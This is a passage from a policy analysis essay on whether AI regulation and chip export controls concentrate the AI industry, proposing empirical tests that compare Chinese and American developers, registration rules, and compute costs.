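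The conditions on chip sales also favour large cloud companies. The January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen everyone who uses the chips remotely, which is easier for Alibaba than for a start-up renting out a few hundred chips. Outside China, the AI Diffusion Rule would have given approved cloud companies their own large allowances while others competed for chips under national caps. The November 2026 chip rule has a similar effect because it exempts American companies but not their local competitors. A small cloud company may lose customers even if there are plenty of chips.

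### Separating regulation from the cost of compute

The number of frontier labs is a poor test of whether regulation concentrates the industry, because compute became more expensive while governments were adding rules. A better test would follow many developers, starting before each rule was introduced, and record their funding, access to chips, compliance spending and reasons for abandoning projects. It should measure market share by revenue or the amount of text that models process, since a company can release dozens of models that hardly anyone uses.

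In China, researchers could compare AI services for the public with those that businesses use only internally, which generally do not need registration. If registration deters small companies, their share of new services for the public should have fallen after August 2023 relative to their share of new internal services. If compute is the main barrier, their share should have fallen in both. The Cyberspace Administration could make this test much better by releasing application dates and rejections by company size.

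To test whether chip controls concentrate the industry, researchers could compare Chinese start-ups with American ones that had raised similar amounts by October 2022 or soon after. If six in ten of the Chinese start-ups later stopped training base models and four in ten of the American ones did, conditions specific to China, including the controls, would account for at most the difference of two in ten. Researchers could then check whether the Chinese companies that stopped had fewer stockpiled or rented chips than those that continued.

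In the United States, compute prices and legal duties change at different times, so their effects can be studied separately. If the price of renting chips fell by half and many more companies began training large models, that would show that cost had been the main obstacle. If companies with enough money and chips to cross a legal threshold instead stopped just below it, or sold themselves to a larger developer just before crossing it, Sacks's argument would have much better support than it has now.
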